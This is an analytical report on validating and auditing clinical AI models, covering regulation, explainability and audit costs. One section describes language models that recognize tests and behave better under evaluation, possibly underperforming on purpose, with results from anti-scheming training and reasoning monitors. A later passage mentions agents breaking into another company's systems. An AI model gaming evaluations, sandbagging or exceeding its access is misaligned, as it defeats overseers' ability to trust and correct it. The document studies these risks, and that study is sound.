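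The description of the data is probably more useful for finding shortcuts. The draft covers the sites, the equipment, the mix of disease severity, and the source and uncertainty of the correct answers. With this description for a sepsis model, a reviewer would know whether the maker had identified sepsis from billing codes or clinical criteria. That difference complicated the comparison between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

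The FDA's draft discusses explanation tools mainly as something to show the device's users. The agency thinks these tools can increase transparency and users' confidence, but warns that a poorly designed one could "significantly mislead users". It recommends testing them for the group that will use them.

The draft recommendations about testing the exact version matter because many AI devices change after approval. Congress has allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes and how the maker will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a maker who follows the plan doesn't need a new submission for each change. If a change involves retraining, the plan should require repeating the stress tests for known shortcuts.

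### Devices built on language models

By June 2026, the FDA had apparently not authorized any device based on generative AI, such as a language model. In August, it published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance. The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

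The agency is considering an approval process similar to the way doctors qualify. According to the summary of the paper in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a maker would first test the device on benchmarks of medical knowledge, safe behavior, communication and performance in new settings. Clinical tests in realistic conditions would follow. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs.

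Benchmarks of medical knowledge are a weak point in this plan. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested could answer many questions about images they never received, which the exams that certify doctors don't have to guard against. The clinical stage would be a better check if it includes cases where the likely cues suggest the wrong answer.

The discussion paper also notes that device makers may know little about the underlying model because another company supplies it. The maker may have only query access. A regulator who wanted an internal audit would then have to get the weights, or the results of an audit, from the supplier, which never applied for approval.

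### Reporting guidelines and European law

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for research papers about clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024 to update an older guideline. Its 27 items cover what a paper should report and set no standard for model performance. Under the checklist, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and the results of any analysis of how performance varies between hospitals. They should identify any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. They should also describe the model in enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients.

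That last item helps outside auditors because they can query a model that others can run. But a paper can follow the whole checklist and still report a bad model. It can also leave out external validation, as long as it makes clear what kind of evaluation was done.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including some medical devices and systems that help decide on jobs, education or credit. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed those duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

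The Act requires test data that are sufficiently representative and suit the geographical and clinical setting where the system will operate. The data don't necessarily have to come from another site. A hospital group that develops a model for its own patients could reasonably argue that its own data are the most representative. Providers must also document the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and the system must be robust against errors, faults and inconsistencies. The general wording leaves the choice of tests largely to technical standards and to whoever assesses the product.

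Unlike the FDA's draft, the Act gives assessors a way to examine the model itself. Medical devices above the lowest risk classes need a check by a notified body, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products. Under the Act as adopted, a notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted other reasonable means of verification and made a reasoned request. An assessor whose behavioral tests find no fault may therefore have no reason to request access, even though the best reason to have the parameters is to find faults that those tests can't reveal.

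| | FDA draft guidance | TRIPOD+AI | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Recommendations, still a draft in October 2026 | Voluntary reporting checklist | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| External data | Generally recommended | Report how the evaluation data differ from the development data | Representative data, but not necessarily from another site |
| Subgroup results | Recommended, including by site and equipment | Report for key subgroups | Document accuracy for particular groups |
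| Robustness tests | Recommended for foreseeable changes | No separate item | Robustness required in general terms |
| Internals | Written description | Enough detail to run the model | Access to parameters as a last resort |

### Should validation come before explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends the emphasis on testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, producing accurate results and verifying them can matter more than explaining them. He therefore wants AI systems to be carefully validated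 for a well-defined task, with limits on using them for anything else.

The comparison with drugs offers limited reassurance. Aspirin acts on bodies that work in much the same way everywhere, but the effect of a model's shortcut depends on local habits, such as whether doctors draw on the skin before photographing it. Drug trials also usually assign patients at random and track their outcomes, while most tests of medical models use old records.

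London's requirement that a model be used only where somebody has validated it answers part of this objection, but it assumes people know which conditions matter. A hospital would probably check that its patients' ages and its scanners are similar to those in the validation study. Before DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 detectors, few people would have thought to check the position of patients' shoulders.

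Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more directly against explanation tools in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map may highlight part of the lung on an X-ray that a model labels as pneumonia. The doctor can't tell whether the model responded to cloudiness, the edge of the heart or something else there, and may assume it used what a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation instead of explanations of single decisions.

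The evidence in the earlier sections mostly supports Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue against using explanation methods to reassure a doctor about one patient. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the 200 people judging models seldom rejected flawed ones, whichever tool they used. Ghassemi and colleagues still see a use for explanation methods in troubleshooting and auditing, where the aim is to find a model's faults.

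Validation also has a limit that adding more patients won't remove. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes records in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern could recommend treating patients with asthma at home, where they wouldn't get that care.

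The mistake would improve the model's score in a test at another hospital, because that hospital probably also gives patients with asthma more care. The researchers noticed the pattern because a rule-based system trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

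The asthma case is good evidence that validation can miss a dangerous flaw, but it supports internal audits less than it seems to. A doctor with query access could have changed "asthma" from no to yes for a few patients and watched the predicted risk fall. The readable rule helped by making someone suspicious of asthma. A program can run the same check on every input of a small clinical model, but not on every possible cue in an X-ray.

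### Models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) rejects both unexplained models and explanations added afterward. She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user doesn't know which cases those are.

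She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker keeps the formula secret. On data from Florida, a model with a few short rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin reasons that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read.

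Later evidence supports her view for records with a few meaningful inputs. Among Liu and Yang's stroke models, the logistic regressions and boosting machines had about the same AUC as the neural networks. Someone buying a model of this kind should ask why it needs to be unreadable.

A readable model can still be wrong. The asthma pattern would also appear in a readable model, and someone with medical knowledge would have to recognize and remove it. Reading a model also gives false alarms, because the curves of a boosting machine contain many small jumps caused by noise in the data. If a readable model is trained on records that omit some deaths, it will show a low risk for the affected group, with no sign that the records are the cause.

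Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training data, and so classify a bird as a certain species because its head resembles a stored example. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not always whether it matched them by shape, color or sharpness. Ghassemi and colleagues find the same gap in heat maps.

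American law already gives readability some weight. According to the Congressional Research Service, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations. Such software doesn't go through FDA review before sale, so the doctor's ability to judge its reasons partly replaces that review. That makes sense for a tool that quotes a treatment guideline, but it would be risky for a statistical model whose stated reasons look sensible and leave out a shortcut it relies on.

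### Models that recognize a test

Companies that develop large language models mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. They publish their evidence, most of it from behavioral tests, in reports called system cards. A model that recognizes when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, can behave well enough to pass and then behave worse in use. This is one reason to examine the model's internals as well.

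Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of risky situations in ordinary use, but in only 1% of those that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Running more tests of the same kind makes the 2.8% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%. Signs that a model is being tested can act as a cue, as surgical ink does, but they are present throughout the test set and absent when the model is in use.

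When asked, models can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separated the two with an AUC of 0.83, and a human comparison group reached 0.92. These results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they recognize a test.

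In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, and the published rates don't show how much.

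A model's written reasoning is the easiest thing for a developer to check. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) reports that a monitor reading the model's reasoning flagged deception in 2.1% of its answers in a sample of realistic conversations, compared with 4.8% for o3. The monitor sees more than an ordinary user does, but this isn't an internal audit as defined here because the monitor reads text instead of activations. It also misses anything the model doesn't write down.

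Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. Anthropic's researchers also compared the model's internal features at different stages of training and found that some related to fake or suspicious content had become stronger. They then suppressed such features while testing the model, using the same kind of steering that Cyberey and colleagues used for gender.

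With the signals suppressed, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested. Anthropic released the model anyway and called it its most aligned so far. Internal inspection changed how much confidence the behavioral results deserved here, but it didn't replace behavioral testing, because the researchers still measured the effect of suppression by watching what the model did.

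All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic trained the model, chose the tests, built the internal tools and decided on the release. Outside researchers could repeat the behavioral tests, but they would need the model's weights to repeat the suppression.

In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues tested whether models can reason about their own situation and evade oversight, and concluded that the models of the time did not show concerning levels of either ability. If a model can't work out how to exploit its situation, its developer has less reason to worry about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and a model that recognizes these tests could deliberately do badly on them.

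Steering a model's activations to suppress evaluation awareness can also damage its behavior in unrelated ways. For example, the model may break rules because steering has made it generally confused. Researchers therefore need a control, such as steering equally hard in a random direction, and should count only the misbehavior beyond what the control produces.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a model whose behavior in ordinary use they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was in a test but not in ordinary use. A particular cue in the prompt signaled a test. They calculated a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. Adding the vector made the trained model write code as it would in ordinary use,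 even when the cue was present.

The researchers calculated the vector from the model as it was before the training, so they didn't need to know the planted cue. A developer would also have to work without knowing the cue. But this was another planted behavior, and type hints are harmless and easy to count. A model that picked up evaluation awareness gradually might encode it in several ways, and suppressing one could leave the others working. So if a developer suppresses the signal and sees no change, the model may behave well whether or not it is being tested, or it may still recognize the test.

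## Whether an internal audit repays its cost

Regulators rarely ask for an internal audit, so the people approving a model usually have to decide for themselves whether to pay for one. An audit added after other tests helps only if the model is flawed, the audit catches the flaw, and somebody acts on the finding. Its average value is

p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × D − C,

where

- p is the chance that the model is flawed even though it passed the earlier tests
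- s is the share of those remaining flawed models that the audit catches
- L is the loss avoided by catching a flawed model before use
- f is the share of sound models that the audit wrongly flags
- D is the cost of delaying a sound model
- C is the cost of the audit.

### An example with invented numbers

If 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful shortcut, and external validation catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound models, then 40 flawed and 810 sound models pass. The share of passing models that are flawed, p, is therefore 40/850, or 4.7%.

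An internal audit catches 30% of the remaining flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. A flawed model in use costs $10 million, delaying a sound one costs $500,000, and the audit costs $100,000. On average, the audit loses about $54,000 per model.

The auditor can improve on this by checking each internal finding with counterfactual pairs. If the check cuts false alarms to 5% and costs $10,000 more, the audit gains about $7,000, or about $168,000 if 20% of the models had a shortcut.

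| | Audit alone | Findings checked | Findings checked, 20% flawed at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a flaw after external validation (p) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Loss avoided | $141,000 | $141,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $95,000 | $24,000 | $22,500 |
| Cost of the audit | $100,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Average result | −$54,000 | +$7,000 | +$167,500 |

The last column also applies to a model that nobody could test on outside data and that started with a 10% chance of a flaw, because that chance is still 10%. An internal audit is worth more when external validation is impossible.

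A gain of $7,000 is too small to rely on when every input is a guess. The counterfactual check might miss some real shortcuts, for example because the cue is hard to edit cleanly. If it missed one in ten, the gain would become a loss of about $7,000.

The rule compares the audit with approving the model immediately. The $500,000 is the cost of holding a sound model while people resolve one specific suspicion. If they could find any flaw for the same cost without a specific suspicion to start from, they should check every model with more than about a 4.8% chance of a flaw, and the audit would be unnecessary.

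### Which flaws the audit catches

The result depends heavily on s, which is easy to misread. Studies usually report the share of all flawed models that an audit catches, but s is the share it catches of the flawed models that passed the earlier tests. In this table, the audit always catches 30 of 100 flawed models and external validation always catches 60, so only the overlap between them changes.

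| Models caught by the audit that external validation missed | Share of the remaining 40 | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | −$134,000 |
| 12 | 30% | +$7,000 |
| 30 | 75% | +$219,000 |

The studies with planted flaws did not first remove the models that external validation would have caught, so their detection rates can't be used directly as s. An approver can still reason about which flaws both methods would catch. A cue tied to one hospital's scanner is likely to fail at the next hospital, so external validation will often expose it. A model that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs would often pass external validation, but an attribution map could well highlight the tube because it occupies a definite place in the picture. An internal audit is therefore more likely to be worth its cost if the auditor looks for cues that would be present at every test site.

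Liu and Yang's auditor had a false alarm rate of 88% when any listed problem counted as an alarm. At that rate, false alarms would add about $419,000 to the cost of each audit in this example.

### Putting a price on a flaw

Few hospitals know what a flawed model would cost them. *Valuing diagnostic AI* calculates the savings from a diagnostic tool, using illustrative prices of €2,000 for each missed case and €150 for each false positive. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, the tool avoids 5 missed cases and 27 false positives, which saves €14,050. After a fee of €12 per case, the payer saves a net €2,050.

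If a shortcut reduced the share of sick patients that the tool detects from 90% to 60%, the tool would miss 30 more of them per 1,000 patients, which would cost €60,000 at the same prices. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would lose €1.2 million a year, and the loss would reach €10 million after about 167,000 patients. These prices cover only what a payer spends later, so they leave out most of the harm to patients.

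For that one hospital, counting a single year and ignoring the exchange rate, the audit in the example would avoid about 17,000 in losses and cost 134,000, including the cost of false alarms. But a vendor that sells the model to 50 hospitals can protect all of them with one audit. Vendors are therefore usually better placed than buyers to pay for an audit, although buyers have more reason to want an honest answer.

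Monitoring also reduces what the audit can save. If the hospital would notice the flaw after half of the $10 million in harm had occurred, the audit can prevent only that half, and its gain of $7,000 becomes a loss of about $63,000.

### Computing costs

Auditing a small clinical model takes little computing time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 16 minutes to audit one of Liu and Yang's stroke models, and the longest run took 32. It took a median of 13 minutes with a calculator on the simulated patients. A script searched the network with unrecorded deaths in under a second.

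*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents ModelAuditor, a language-model-based tool that picks likely distribution shifts, simulates them and writes a report. A complete audit cost less than $0.50 and took 5–10 minutes on a laptop. At that price there is little reason to skip the audit, but simulated shifts can't replace testing on patients from another hospital.

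Some audits need many queries. *CAFÉ* (2025) describes a black-box test of whether a model has discarded information it was supposed to unlearn. The test used between 6,240 and 31,200 queries on 240 cases and ran in under a second on a laptop. If a vendor charged one cent per query, the queries would cost between $62 and $312.

Language models cost more to audit because they write long answers that vary from one try to the next. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims that language models have improved themselves, spent $1,465 on its three main audits, mostly to generate answers. One typical design collects 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems from each of four saved versions of the model, or about 600,000 answers in total. An auditor can estimate the cost beforehand by multiplying the number of answers by their average length in tokens and the price per token.

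An auditor can also use more computing to send fewer queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this for fairness audits of language models. Its 196 runs took 828 hours on graphics processors, or about four hours each, and most of that time was spent choosing queries and updating a local model.

### Staff time

People's time usually costs more than computing. In the stroke study, each run listed about 12 problems on average. If a specialist spent half an hour on each problem, 16 minutes of computing would create six hours of work, unless a program checked the problems first, as Liu and Yang recommend.

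*Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system that ran AI on its own machines and paid more than $100,000 a year per employee and more than $200,000 for servers. At that salary, the $100,000 audit in the example would pay for at most a year of one person's work. Another health system offered a note-writing tool to 2,400 clinicians with no apparent added cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to support it. An audit may also require work from the hospital's own staff that isn't included in the auditor's invoice.

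The few people at a hospital who could run an internal audit often have other safety work to do. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists tasks a hospital's data staff must be able to do, including matching data formats, validating models locally, and monitoring and recalibrating them. If an internal audit takes those people away from external validation, the hospital will probably catch fewer flaws.

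### Getting data from another hospital

External validation requires someone to prepare the data. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), who develop and install models at Duke Health, cite their team's 2017 estimate that implementing one model at one institution costs nearly $220,000 (*Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*). Each new site has to repeat much of the work because hospitals heavily customize their record systems. The estimate covers putting a model into use, so a test alone should cost less.

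In the example, external validation avoids $600,000 in losses and causes false alarms that cost $45,000, so it is worth up to $555,000. That would cover even two new sites at $220,000 each. The internal audit that follows, with its findings checked, is worth at most about $117,000.

Shared data formats can make validation much faster. *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* reports that five research sites tested a stroke model within 60 days. According to the paper, more than three years otherwise pass on average before another researcher implements a published model. The 60 days don't include the time the sites had already spent converting their records to the common format.

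Privacy rules can add long delays. *Machine Learning for Predicting Mortality in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* describes ethics reviews and slow administrative procedures for sharing patient data between heart centers. The researchers avoided them by sending the models to the other center and rebuilding the data processing there.

Sending code to another hospital still leaves its staff with preparation work. In *Machine Learning Predicts Cerebral Vasospasm in Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Patients*, a team at UCLA sent its code to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff there matched the inputs by hand and checked several times that they had chosen the same kinds of patients, then returned only summary statistics. Vanderbilt retrained the model on its own patients, so the study tested whether the training method worked at a second hospital. An approver would also need a test of the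 finished model.

### When the vendor keeps the weights

Companies resist giving auditors access because of trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow that access can be even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed on beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

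For a clinical model with a few dozen inputs, an auditor probably loses little if the vendor refuses to share the weights, since Liu and Yang's auditor did as well without them. Goyal and colleagues studied when access matters more by training small neural networks as detectors for three auditing tasks and varying the amount of access, the number of queries and the size of the detector.

In the first task, the detector estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs. An auditor who wants to measure unequal treatment should therefore ask the vendor for more queries rather than more access.

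Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance. Access to the model's raw score and then to its internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 in total. Both tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, so the gains may differ in size for larger models.

The third task's detectors looked for lies by four large language models. With only the text of 3,000 conversations and some information about word probabilities, they had an average AUC of 0.90. With activations from the layer nearest the output, they reached 0.92 using 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Deeper layers added little for three of the four models. A vendor that refuses to hand over its weights might agree to provide that one layer's activations, and the auditor would lose little.

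The detectors improved mostly on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and all the data, their average AUC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. More access made them worse on some kinds. This weakens the case for paying for access to find unexpected flaws. If an audit's catch rate fell from 30% to 15% on unfamiliar flaws, the example's $7,000 gain would become a loss of about $63,000.

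### A working order of tests

Cheap tests should come early, both because they may settle the matter and because their results help direct the expensive ones.

1. Sort models by what a failure could cost. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* describes a health system that uses a short set of questions for this and reserves a full review for cases that need one. It rated about half of the tools low-risk.
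2. Write down the intended use, then read the documentation. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* starts with the patients, the setting, the decision and its timing, and the actions that may follow. The approver should also ask how the developer defined a positive case and how common positive cases were at each training site.
3. If the training data are available, check whether a suspected cue alone predicts the label.
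4. Freeze the model and validate it externally, with calibration and results by subgroup.
5. Test each suspected cue with counterfactual pairs. For a model with few inputs, also run a script or a language model that searches for odd behavior through queries.
6. Run a stress test on every cue that moved the output.
7. Recalculate p and pay for an internal audit only if the rule still gives a gain. Confirm each finding with counterfactual pairs and a stress test.
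8. Run the model silently at the hospital that will use it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that many sources recommend this step, in which staff compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes but nobody treats patients on the basis of them.

Step 7 requires a new calculation because each test a model passes lowers the chance that it is still flawed. In the example, suppose a query-only audit costs $10,000 and catches 30% of the flawed models left after external validation, with 5% false alarms. That audit gains about $107,000. Among the models that pass it, the chance of a flaw falls to 3.5%, and an internal audit that catches 30% of the remaining flawed models now loses about $29,000 instead of gaining $7,000.

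The order should change in some cases. An approver who already suspects that a model relies on surgical ink should begin with counterfactual pairs, which may need only existing photographs. If a language model may recognize that it is being tested, internal work should come earlier.

### What to do with the result

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| The model passes, and further tests would cost more than they save | Approve it for the tested use and monitor it |
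| It fails only for certain sites, equipment or patients | Restrict it to the conditions in which it worked |
| The ranking of patients holds, but the predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate it and test it again |
| A cue changes the output and costs accuracy | Retrain the model, or refuse it if retraining fails |
| An internal tool flags a cue, but changing the cue has no effect on the output | Approve it if the edit was clean, and record the finding |
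| Nobody can edit the flagged cue cleanly | Hold the model and collect real cases in which the cue and the right answer disagree |

A restriction on a model's use works only if somebody can enforce it. Having the software reject photographs with violet marks is more effective than telling doctors not to use a skin classifier on inked moles. Estimating how many patients the restriction excludes also helps, since a model that can't handle most of a clinic's patients may not be worth installing.

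A retrained model needs new tests on cases that the developer did not use in the retraining. If the developer trained the model until a concept probe could no longer find the cue, the same probe can't show that the retraining worked, but a stress test can.

Before approving a model, the hospital should decide who can pause it and what result would make them do so. For example, the hospital might pause a model that detected 90% of sick patients in validation if it detects fewer than 75 of the next 100 sick patients. This rule would almost never pause a model that still detects 90%, and would nearly always pause one that has fallen to 60%. But if 10% of patients are sick, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients to apply the rule once, and by then a model that has fallen to 60% will have missed about 30 more sick patients than expected. A silent run can find the same drop without relying on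 the model for anyone's care.

Monitoring should also cover what people do with the outputs, because clinicians can learn to ignore a model's alarms even while it stays accurate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends tracking the number of alerts, how often clinicians override them, how long they take to act, and changes in tests, treatments and patient outcomes.

### Mistakes in reading the results

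A clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed but doesn't eliminate it. In the example with checked findings, 40 of the 850 models that passed external validation are flawed. The internal audit catches 12 of them and misses 28. It also clears about 770 sound models, so a model with a clean result has a 3.5% chance of being flawed, compared with 4.7% before the audit. If each flawed model costs $10 million, the remaining risk costs an average of about $350,000 per cleared model.

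An approver can also put too much weight on an alarm. Without the counterfactual check, the audit flags 12 flawed and 162 sound models, so only 7% of its alarms are right. The check raises that to 23%. An alarm still justifies a pause here because a flaw costs much more than a delay, but it doesn't justify rejecting the model permanently. Some sound models will fail the counterfactual check because a cue changes their output without making it less accurate, and a stress test can clear these models.

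Passing several tests can look like stronger evidence than it is. If external validation, the stress test and the internal audit all use patients from hospitals with the same practices, a model that relies on a shortcut could pass all three. For each new test, the approver should ask which flaw it could find that the others would miss, and spend the money elsewhere if nobody can name one.
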